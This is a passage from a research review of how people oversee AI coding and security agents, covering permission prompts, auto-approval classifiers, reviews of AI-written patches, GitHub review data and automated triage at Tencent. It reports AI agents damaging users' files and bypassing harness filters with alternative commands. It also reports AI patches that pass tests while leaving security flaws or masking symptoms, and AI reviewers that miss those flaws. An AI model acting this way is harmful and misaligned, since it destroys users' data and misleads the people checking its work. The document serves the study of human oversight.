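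Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which lets users grant narrower permissions. For the same search, a user might permit only the current file or only the sales folder. ConLeash then allows further searches within that limit and prompts the user again when the agent goes outside it.

Sixteen people, recruited mostly through university departments and LinkedIn, tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash could then approve 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking. The participants could also write rules that no later approval could override, such as "never send the W-2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48 such rules. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

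Yan's participants mostly avoided lasting decisions, while people using ConLeash made them often. Timing may partly explain the difference, although the tasks and participants also differed. Yan asked people to set rules before they had seen any actions, whereas ConLeash users decided when they had a specific file and purpose in front of them. A company could try ConLeash's approach with its security agent by letting an engineer approve "run this test against any page on the test copy" when the first request appears.

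ConLeash's study was small, with 16 participants. A high rate of lasting permissions reduces work safely only if people choose sensible limits and read the prompt when the agent crosses one. Before the study, only 3 participants said that they read prompts carefully.

### Reports of damaged files

Real cases show what can happen when approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports about agents and users' files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused known damage.

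Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 reports. Faults in the software surrounding the model, such as filters that an agent could bypass with a different command, contributed to 218. A report could have several causes.

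In 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, users could not fully recover what they had lost. They recovered it easily in 31% and with considerable effort in the rest. These figures can't show how often agents damage files or how often approval prevents it, because few people post a public report about a dangerous command that they read and refused.

Researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, so the user reviews the work once at the end instead of answering many requests along the way. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents corrected the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. The file system can't undo the leak of a password, so the agent still needs the user's approval before it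 opens sensitive files.

### Applying the results to security agents

None of these experiments used an AppSec agent, which matters as much for automated approval as for human approval. A security agent's legitimate work often looks like an attack, such as when it sends hostile text to a search box, tries to log in as someone else or looks for exposed passwords. Auto mode's standard rules block an agent that searches for usable credentials, so they may wrongly block far more than 0.4% of safe actions in security testing. If they blocked 5%, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 400 safe actions, and Claude Code would start asking the user again, so the prompts would return in the longest and busiest sessions.

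Whether to approve a security agent's action also depends more on the target than it did in Anthropic's experiment, which used clearly dangerous commands. A database injection may be routine or a serious breach depending on where the agent runs it. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more of the facts, so a security engineer would probably also benefit from a prompt that named the server and the data at risk.

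The exact rates won't carry over to a trained security team, but the experiments give good reason to doubt that a person clicking "allow" provides much protection, even against obvious dangers. Security expertise may help people recognise a bad command, though only if they read it.

Whether an action is permitted also has little to do with whether the patch is good. *From Delegation to Action Approval* advises teams to review actions and code separately. The crude repair that deletes apostrophes is an ordinary edit to a project file, so auto mode would allow it without running the classifier. A developer using manual approval would see the edit, perhaps among dozens of requests that afternoon. In auto mode, the first person to judge it may be whoever opens the pull request.

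## Experiments on reviewing finished code and patches

The code in an agent's pull request has usually passed its tests before a person opens it, so most of the remaining mistakes are silent defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find them.

### Six tasks, two of them silently wrong

Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks, such as merging class timetables or adding up members' charges. In each task they asked a coding agent to write one function. They could read, edit and run the code, but could submit it only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered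 only basic functionality.

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions. Some of the improvement may come from learning that the tasks contained traps, and one participant said so. The first-round rate of 28% is probably closer to the rate in ordinary work, where a reviewer may not hear about a bad patch for months.

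People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects that had a confidence rating, and average confidence hardly fell after people had seen their first results. A company might learn slightly more by asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked than by asking how confident they are, provided it compared each person's answers with their usual ones. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed.

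They also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect also had to repair it, so this doesn't prove that five more minutes of reading would have helped. People spent 62% of the time without typing in the successful tasks and about 43% in the others. A manager who judged reviewers by their visible activity could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

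### Where the checking went wrong

Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, for example by running the code or questioning the agent. In 23 of those tasks, however, the extra checks were generic. Participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for.

They examined a risk specific to the requirements in 40 tasks, and in 35 of these their check produced evidence of the defect, such as a wrong balance. They recognised the problem in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without following these steps.

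Once the evidence was on the screen, people fixed 26 of 35 defects (74%). In the other 36 tasks, they fixed two. Thinking of the right test seems to have been the difficult part, although better programmers may also be the ones who think of it. The second round fits this explanation, because people made extra checks about as often as before but recognised 54% of the defects instead of 31%.

### The effect of a visible failure

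Participants did the three kinds of task in different orders, and each person kept the same order in both rounds. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. A visible failure may make people suspicious, and a single success may be enough to restore their trust. If so, reviewers would be more likely to miss a bad patch from a more reliable agent, because nearly every bad patch would follow a run of good ones.

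The evidence for this is thin. All 11 tasks came from the same six people, so a few weak programmers could have produced much of the difference. The result held after an adjustment for task difficulty, but its p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, participants fixed roughly 40% of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had occurred earlier in the round.

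The participants were also not typical maintainers. Six described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. The beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the intermediate group 39% and the advanced group 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. An engineer who knows the code might do better still. But the tasks were easier than most patch reviews, since each involved one short function with all its requirements listed beside it. None of the tasks concerned security, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low.

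Results also varied by defect. Participants fixed the billing mistake in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 people noticed that the timetable program merged classes that ran back to back. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to any particular kind of flaw.

### Judging tests that an AI has written

If thinking of the right test is the hard part, the agent could write the tests and the reviewer could read those instead of the whole patch. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report an experiment on this idea with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each person saw ten short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the result), and judged whether each assertion was correct.

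They accepted 74% of the correct assertions, but also 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One incorrect assertion was for a function that returned the items two lists had in common, without repeats. The assertion failed whenever the first list contained one of those items twice, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed.

Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions and 10 are wrong. At these rates, reviewers would reject about 28 assertions, only five of them wrong, and accept the other five wrong ones. Half the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers may be even less alert when mistakes are rare. The assertions also came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model might write fewer wrong assertions, but its mistakes would not necessarily be easier to spot.

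Plain-English explanations did not improve people's judgment. People whose explanation left out part of what the assertion required were less accurate than those who got an exact explanation, and more confident than those who got none. An incomplete pull request description could have the same effect on a maintainer. Experience didn't help in this study, unlike in the one by Dissanayake and colleagues.

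Neither experiment had security engineers or maintainers judge AI-written security patches, so neither shows how many bad patches they would catch. Research on the patches gives a better idea of what they would have to look for.

### Patches that pass the tests and leave a flaw

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks. In 85 tasks, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code. The other 65 came from real security repairs in open-source projects. The runs produced 1,030 usable results.

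The researchers checked each result in four steps:

1. Does the code have valid syntax?
2. Does it pass the available functional checks, including any tests that come with the task?
3. Does Bandit, a static scanner for Python, report a serious flaw?
4. Does a scoring formula rate it as exploitable, for example because text from a user reaches a dangerous command?

Results that passed the first two steps but failed either of the others were suspected silent failures. One researcher read all 252 and confirmed 170, or 16.5% of the usable results. In 39 of the 170, the agent had tried a relevant but incomplete defence.

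This percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often agents fail. The researchers chose some tasks because they expected them to reveal particular kinds of failure, which could raise the rate. Nobody read the results that Bandit and the formula had passed, so some failures probably went uncounted. Confirming failures also required judgment, and a second researcher who reread 35 cases would have rejected three of the 27 that the first had confirmed. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current agents may do much better.

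The types of failure are more useful to a reviewer than the rate.

| Type | Confirmed cases | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48%) | Left out a protection that the task needed |
| Introduction | 52 (31%) | Added a flaw that was not there before |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21%) | Added a defence that an attacker could get round |

In cases of omission, agents often kept the dangerous line and changed the code around it. In one task, an agent had to repair a program that inserted outside text into a system command. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but still ran the command in the same unsafe way. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. New flaws often appeared in settings files, and ten of the new flaws were passwords or keys written directly into the code. A reviewer who reads only the function named in the original finding would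 miss a flaw in another file.

Adding an automatic reviewer did not solve this. Four of the systems divided the work among several agents, and most of their failures had passed through a reviewing agent, which rarely objected to the flaw. On 26 tasks, at least three systems left the same kind of flaw, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. The systems' shared model is a likely reason for this overlap, though the shared tasks and instructions could also explain it.

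The invoice search shows how a reasonable patch can be inadequate. Suppose the agent makes the usual repair and sends the client's name to the database separately from the command. The original attack now fails, a search for O'Brien works, and all the tests pass. But the page also lets bookkeepers sort invoices by date or amount, and the program copies the chosen column's name from the web address into the same command. The agent leaves that line alone, and the usual repair wouldn't work there because databases generally don't accept a column name sent separately.

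An attacker can now insert SQL in place of the column name and extract other firms' data. The tests don't reveal this because they sort only by "date" and "amount". The proper fix is to accept only column names from a short fixed list. The monthly export page may also be vulnerable because it has its own copy of the old search query. A maintainer who reads only the changed lines will see a correct fix to the search box but miss both of these other routes.

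### Expert checks in DARPA's competition

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested automatic repair on a larger scale. In the final, seven systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in real open-source projects without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws.

Research based on this competition uses "correct" in two senses. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) counts a patch as correct if it stops the original crash and passes the project's functional tests. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the competition's organisers also examined the patches by hand afterwards, so passing both checks was not enough. Commercial patch validation relies on similar automatic checks.

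In *SoK*, an analysis of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simpler agents the 63 planted flaws, each with an input that triggered it. Two experts then read the patches that passed every automatic check. They rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval, a basic agent that searches the code and writes a repair.

Some of the rejected patches only hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches fixed only the code path that had crashed. In one project, agents changed the files named in the crash report but missed the combined file that the project compiled. Some patches removed the flaw but changed how the program behaved. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that no test covered.

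Model fees came to about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, and checking each agent's patches took one person-week. If that week was 40 hours spent only on the 53 Claude Code patches, each took about 45 minutes to check. That is close to the one hour per patch at which the agent saved almost no human work in the earlier example of 30 pull requests.

If 38% of those 30 pull requests were faulty, as with Claude Code, the maintainer would receive about 11 bad patches. If they reviewed these in a hurry and caught 39%, the overall rate in *Looks Fine to Me*, they would merge about seven. The two rates come from very different people and tasks, so this is only a rough illustration.

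The competing systems were often more accurate than the two simpler agents. The two highest-scoring teams got 84% and 79% of their submitted patches right. Two other teams got only 32% and 23% right, largely because they submitted many bad patches for one or two projects. A fifth team got every patch right, but it filtered its patches strictly and may have submitted easier ones.

The more accurate teams used at least one extra check. Some tried several inputs that triggered the same flaw, some fed the patched program many new inputs for a few minutes, and some had a model criticise the patch. These methods could reduce the number of bad patches that reach reviewers, but nobody has compared the systems with and without them under equal conditions. Zhang, Park and colleagues note that models released since the final are much better at finding and repairing flaws, so the error rates may already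 be out of date.

### What to give a patch reviewer

These failures suggest that every security patch should come with three things. The first is the exact steps that trigger the flaw, so that the reviewer can see what an attacker gains. The second is a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A test that also passes on the old code doesn't detect the flaw, and a program can check for this, so no one has to judge the test by reading it. The third is a list of other places where the same flaw might exist.

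| Evidence | For the invoice patch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Log in as a test firm, enter the hostile search term and see another firm's invoices | Other ways to reach the same data |
| Test that fails before the patch and passes after it | Repeat that search and require that only the firm's own invoices appear | Damage to ordinary searches, such as one for O'Brien |
| Other affected paths | The sort option and the monthly export page | Any path that the search for similar code overlooked |

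The reviewer would also need tests of legitimate use. A test that searches for the name O'Brien would catch the crude repair that deletes apostrophes, but someone has to think of that test, and the billing task shows how easily people overlook such cases.

None of these experiments gave the full set to one group of patch reviewers and withheld it from another. AIxCC used reproductions as automatic checks, and the rejected patches show that passing one is not enough, but it did not measure whether seeing a reproduction helps a person. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants usually fixed a defect once they had evidence of it, which is the best evidence for giving people a test that exposes the defect. But those participants had produced the evidence themselves, and they might pay less attention to a test result that arrived with the patch.

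The list of affected paths has the least direct evidence to support it. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe actions when they had more of the facts, but those people were judging an agent's actions, not its patches. An incomplete list could also do harm, as incomplete explanations did in the experiment Kaufman and Murali describe. If the agent overlooked the sort option when it wrote the patch, it may also leave that option off the list, giving the maintainer a reason to stop looking. A separate tool should therefore search for every place where the program builds a database command from text.

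If that search finds 12 places that each take five minutes to read, it adds an hour to the maintainer's review of a ten-line patch. The agent could first run a suitable version of the attack against each place and report the results, so the maintainer would have to read only the places it could not test. A useful trial would give maintainers a mixture of good and bad security patches, give half the maintainers these results, and record the mistakes each group caught and the time they took. Merge rates can't replace such a trial, because people also merge patches whose defects they missed.

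## Repository records of how agents' patches are reviewed

People in the experiments knew they were in a study. GitHub records show how maintainers treat agents' work in their normal work, though in less detail. For each pull request, GitHub stores the opening and closing times, who commented or filed a formal review, and whether the project merged it.

The records don't show whether anyone read the code. Suppose the owner of the invoice page studies a patch for half an hour, discusses it with a colleague by private message, and merges it without comment. The public record looks the same as if the owner had merged it unread. If the patch instead waits all weekend and the owner only glances at it on Monday, the recorded review time is about 60 hours.

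Most of the research on agents' pull requests uses a collection called AIDev. Its most-used part contains 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents wrote for 2,807 fairly popular projects, nearly all between December 2024 and the summer of 2025. More than a quarter of them, 8,913, were for one project, mochi. Studies that share this data can't independently confirm one another, and the agents are now old.

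### Where the 61.4 percent figure comes from

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,621 of 33,596 pull requests by agents (61.4%) had no recorded review of any kind, by a person or a program. Only AI agents had reviewed another 7,625, and people took a visible part in the remaining 5,350. The share with no recorded human review is therefore 84%. Later research gives this share as 61.4%, which leaves out the pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed.

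In projects where the collection included pull requests by both agents and people, human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. The high overall figures therefore depend partly on which projects use agents heavily, and they don't show that maintainers neglect agents' work in particular. Duma and colleagues also had to count silent approvals as no review, because they could not tell the two apart.

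The kind of participation did differ. In the same projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone giving an instruction may have read the patch carefully or may just be passing on an error message. The researchers counted most other human comments as review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even the 30% figure overstates how many pull requests got a written assessment from a person.

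*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people produced with AI and found that 79.0% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

More recent data suggests that a few busy contributors may account for much of the difference in review between AI-written and other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI. The share formally reviewed by someone other than the author was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written code, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, which may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But this measure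 would also fall if pull requests had become longer and reviewers wrote as many comments on each as before.

### Security pull requests by agent and type

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the 33,596 pull requests for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", then read the 2,598 matches. They confirmed 1,293 as security-related, or 3.85% of all the pull requests. Projects merged 61.5% of the closed security pull requests, compared with 77.3% of the other closed ones. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest.

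| Agent | Share related to security | Merged: security | Merged: other | Median time to close: security | Median time to close: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 hours | 1.71 hours |
| Copilot | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 hours | 12.87 hours |
| Devin | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 hours | 7.68 hours |
| Cursor | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 hours | 0.89 hours |
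| OpenAI Codex | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 hours | 0.02 hours |

The overall gap in merge rates between security pull requests and the others, 15.8 percentage points, is larger than the gap for any single agent. This is because projects merge most of what Codex writes, and Codex wrote 65% of the whole collection but only about 22% of the security pull requests. If the other pull requests had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the security ones, the gap would have been about 4 points. The mix of agents also explains part of the difference in closing times.

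Half of Codex's security pull requests closed within about four minutes. Developers start Codex from their own tools, so some may have read the code before they opened the pull request, but the record doesn't show whether a given developer did so or never read it at all.

The results also varied with the type of change. The counts add up to more than 1,293 because 14 pull requests belonged to two types.

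| Type of change | Number | Merged | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or extended security feature, such as a login check | 554 | 64.6% | 9.95 hours |
| Repair of a specific flaw | 506 | 53.9% | 3.35 hours |
| Security settings or compliance | 134 | 70.1% | 0.86 hours |
| Update to an outside library | 113 | 65.7% | 4.36 hours |

Repairs of specific flaws are closest to the work of an AppSec agent, and projects merged these least often.

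Siddiq and colleagues attribute most of the overall gap in merge rates to the size of the change, which they measured by the length of its description. When descriptions had up to 69 words, projects merged security and other pull requests at similar rates, between 84% and 87%. When descriptions were longer, projects merged 53.4% of the security pull requests and 60.2% of the others. But description length also varied by agent, with a median for security pull requests of 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the agent.

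The researchers also examined 634 security pull requests by people. Projects merged 79.2% of these, after a median of 7.00 hours. Projects rejected agents' security work more often but closed it sooner. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers scrutinise agents' security work more heavily than people's. That may be true, but the human pull requests came from 198 projects and the agents' from 520, and the comparison did not adjust for size. Reviewers' own accounts suggest a smaller difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less but reported largely the same checks.

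### Weaknesses in merged and rejected patches

A merge shows only that somebody accepted the code. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined the code itself. They used different search terms and a language model to select 675 security-related pull requests from the same 33,596, then ran the static scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change. Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new alert.

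Semgrep flagged merged and rejected pull requests at almost the same rate. Calculated from the published rates for each agent, the totals are 51 of 354 merged pull requests (14%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13%). If reviewers had been catching the problems that Semgrep flags, the rate should have been lower among merged pull requests.

The most common alert, 36% of the total, concerned inefficient text patterns that an attacker can use to make a program hang. But 289 of these 306 alerts came from Copilot pull requests that projects had rejected. In merged code, path traversal was more common than inefficient patterns. It lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder by changing a file name. Database injection, the flaw in the invoice example, made up 17 of the 853 alerts.

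Rabbi and colleagues did not check which Semgrep alerts were real flaws. Reviewers may have recognised some as harmless, and Semgrep will have missed other flaws. The alerts are reason to doubt that reviewers filter out weak patches, but they don't show how many vulnerable patches projects merged.

The paper contrasts these merges with rejections for minor faults such as poor formatting, but that contrast rests on few cases. Formatting explained 3.7% of the 219 rejections. Failed or missing tests, which are not a minor fault in a security patch, explained 4.1%. Maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8%. Another 12.3% of the rejected patches were closed after a period of inactivity, and 10.5% introduced bugs or broke existing uses of the software.

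Rejection is a poor measure of quality for other reasons too. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 8,106 bug fixes of all kinds by the same five agents. Projects merged 65.0% of them. The researchers read 326 of the fixes that projects had closed without merging and found that 22.1% repeated work already done in another pull request, 18.1% failed tests, and 15.3% were wrong or incomplete. Nobody had reviewed 4.6%. Technical causes together explained only 39%. A duplicate fix may be good, but someone still has to open it and discover that the project no longer needs it.

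### Follow-up fixes

Another measure of merged code is how often somebody has to repair it. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured this in *Who Finishes the Job?* using merged pull requests from AIDev. They looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, merged within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each one repaired the specific earlier change. A person rechecked 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that it was right about 54.

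Over the same period, a confirmed fix followed 3.68% of 2,012 merges by agents and 2.34% of 4,063 merges by people, a modest difference. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The study covered all kinds of code, not just security patches.

The agent that did the original work opened 69.6% of the fixes to it, while people opened 27.4%. People opened 38.4% of the fixes to Codex's work. When an agent fixes its own mistake, a developer doesn't have to write the fix, but a maintainer has another pull request to review.

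These rates include only problems that somebody noticed and fixed within a month. The study would miss the O'Brien defect if it were found after six weeks, or if a developer repaired it in a different file. Closer monitoring on a project may also uncover more of its agents' mistakes and make those agents look worse.

### Whether longer review means better review

Siddiq and colleagues treat a long time to close a pull request as one sign of scrutiny, and support this with comment counts, which averaged 2.5 for security pull requests and 1.0 for others. But they counted all comments, so some of the extra discussion may be between AI agents. Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in the same collection.

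Pull requests also wait for other reasons. In the analysis by Rabbi and colleagues, security pull requests stayed open longer when the project's automatic tests took longer to run, and closed sooner when the requester had a better record of earlier merges. Neither factor is strong evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all projects, patches that stayed open longer needed slightly fewer repairs afterwards, as would be expected if longer review caught more faults. They found no significant link when they compared merges within the same project. Changes that had taken more commits (separately saved steps of work) were much more likely to need another fix. The odds of another fix were 6.1 times as high with ten times as many commits, and 2.4 times as high with ten times as many review comments and similar entries. Discussion probably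 didn't cause the faults, because difficult changes attract more discussion and also go wrong more often. This makes any benefit from the review hard to see.

In the experiment on silent defects, people who fixed a defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it. GitHub records might not show such a difference, because they measure hours until closing rather than minutes of work. A maintainer could spend ten minutes reading each patch instead of five without visibly changing these records.

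### Review load at one company

Public projects rarely show how much work each reviewer has. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's internal records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

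By April 2026, active developers at one company were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI use probably caused much, but not necessarily all, of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is a rise of about 1.5 times. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers regard the result as close to the best case.

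Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because more people were also contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table applies the published rates to every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

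| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, mostly by approving them without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically.

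Reviewers can read a patch carefully and approve it without comment, so the table doesn't prove that they stopped paying attention. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and larger ones, so reading everything as closely as before would have taken far more time. The records don't show whether reviewers had that extra time.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They got about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign both of more engagement from reviewers and of code arriving faster than people can review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a different result by Zhong and colleagues, who found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations.

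### Why steady revert rates do not establish security

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly over the study, and the share that it merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat and regard the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

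A stable merge rate means little when review has become lighter, because the same share of patches can pass an easier test. The revert rate can also be misleading. It fell even though reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, because pull requests rose 1.8 times.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written merge, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, but the researchers had no file-level data to connect a fix to the code it repaired.

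Security flaws are especially unlikely to lead to a revert. Suppose the accounting company merges the patch that secures the invoice search box but leaves the sort option open to the same attack. The page works, so customers have no reason to complain and nobody reverts the patch. If a researcher reports the flaw a year later, the company will probably write another patch, because reverting the first one would reopen the search box to attack.

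Even a large increase in hidden flaws could leave the revert rate almost unchanged. For example, a company might merge 1,000 patches a month and revert 10 for visible faults. Lighter review might then raise the number of patches with hidden security flaws from 5 to 20. If somebody finds and reverts one in twenty of the flawed patches during the study, the extra 15 add less than one revert.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review and to monitor which code people no longer read. To learn whether that code is secure, a company could audit a random sample of merged patches, including some that no person reviewed, and compare the flaws with those in a sample from before the change.

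## Tests of automated triage: fewer false alarms and missed flaws

Repository records begin with a pull request, so they leave out every finding that triage closes. If an agent wrongly decides that the invoice search is safe, nobody writes a patch, so there is nothing to review. A test of automated triage therefore has to count both the false alarms and the real flaws that the agent dismisses.

### How an agent triages a finding

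The agent first reads the code around the line the scanner reported, then traces whether an attacker's text can reach the dangerous operation. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that seemed to put text from a browser cookie into a database command, but would do so only if (7 × 18) + 106 was 200 or less. The agent calculated that it was 232 and correctly closed the finding.

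The evidence that an alarm is false is often in another file. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 false alarms that an agent recognised and the same model without tools did not. In about half of them, the agent had opened at least one file besides the main one. Letting the agent search also worked better than giving the model all the right files at once. In a separate test on C and C++ code, the agent recognised 21 of 22 false alarms, while the model recognised only 8 when given the same files in a single prompt.

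If an attacker seems able to reach the flaw, the agent can try to reproduce it on a test copy. It also merges duplicates, so people have less to read when one repair covers several findings. But the export page has its own copy of the invoice search query, so if the agent merges those two findings, the export page's flaw may disappear from the list. The agent then closes the finding or escalates it to a person.

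Agents don't always work in this order. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system in which a model can remove duplicates, rank findings and classify them before the system spends money on a test environment. The model's output may then determine which findings the system tries to reproduce. Some systems guard against technical failure at this stage. *QASecClaw* (2026), for example, keeps a whole batch of findings if the model fails to answer properly, much as GitLab's agent does. This safeguard doesn't catch well-formed answers that are wrong.

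### Reproduction and written judgment

Other people can check a reproduced attack by running it again, but to check a model's written judgment, someone has to assess its argument about the code. *AXE* (2026) points out that a successful exploit confirms a flaw, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the code is safe. Suppose the test copy of the accounting software contains only one firm. The attack on the invoice search works, but there are no other firms' invoices for it to reveal, so the agent might wrongly close the finding.

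Even a successful reproduction can mislead if the test copy differs from the real system. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents looked for flaws in web applications and ran the attacks, but many false positives still got through. A further round of automated triage left half the reports for people to check. They read each report, set up the website, ran the attack and examined the code. For some reports, they also wrote a patch and ran the attack again.

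*Antiproof* aims to reduce this work by having people review the test environment and the program that decides whether an attack succeeded. They would do this once for each configuration and each kind of attack, rather than for each finding. This could save a lot of time when hundreds of findings share an environment, but a mistake in that environment could affect all of them.

### Filtering findings at Tencent

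The best industrial evidence comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 findings from the scanner that checks Tencent's advertising software. Developers had judged each finding during their normal work, and a second reviewer had rechecked the ones they dismissed. These reviews classified 328 findings as false alarms and 105 as real bugs. All 433 findings concerned three kinds of bug that can crash a program, such as division by zero, and none concerned web flaws such as database injection.

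Four models performed badly with a basic prompt, removing between 26% and 52% of the false alarms and dismissing between 16% and 38% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which a bug could occur, then uses a model to judge whether they can all hold. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs, depending on the model.

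The time saved depends on whether people still review the findings that the filter dismisses. At Tencent's rate of about ten minutes per finding in each round, the two rounds of human review would take about 127 hours for this set. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA kept about 111 findings. Reading only those and rechecking the ones judged false would take about 22 hours, a saving of more than 80%, but nobody would see the 13 real bugs that the filter had dismissed. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one round of review instead. If a person still read every finding once, which is safer, the work would take 72 hours, a saving of a little over 40%.

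Du and colleagues say companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. No version of LLM4PFA kept that many. Only two of the tested settings did, and each removed only about a quarter of the false alarms.

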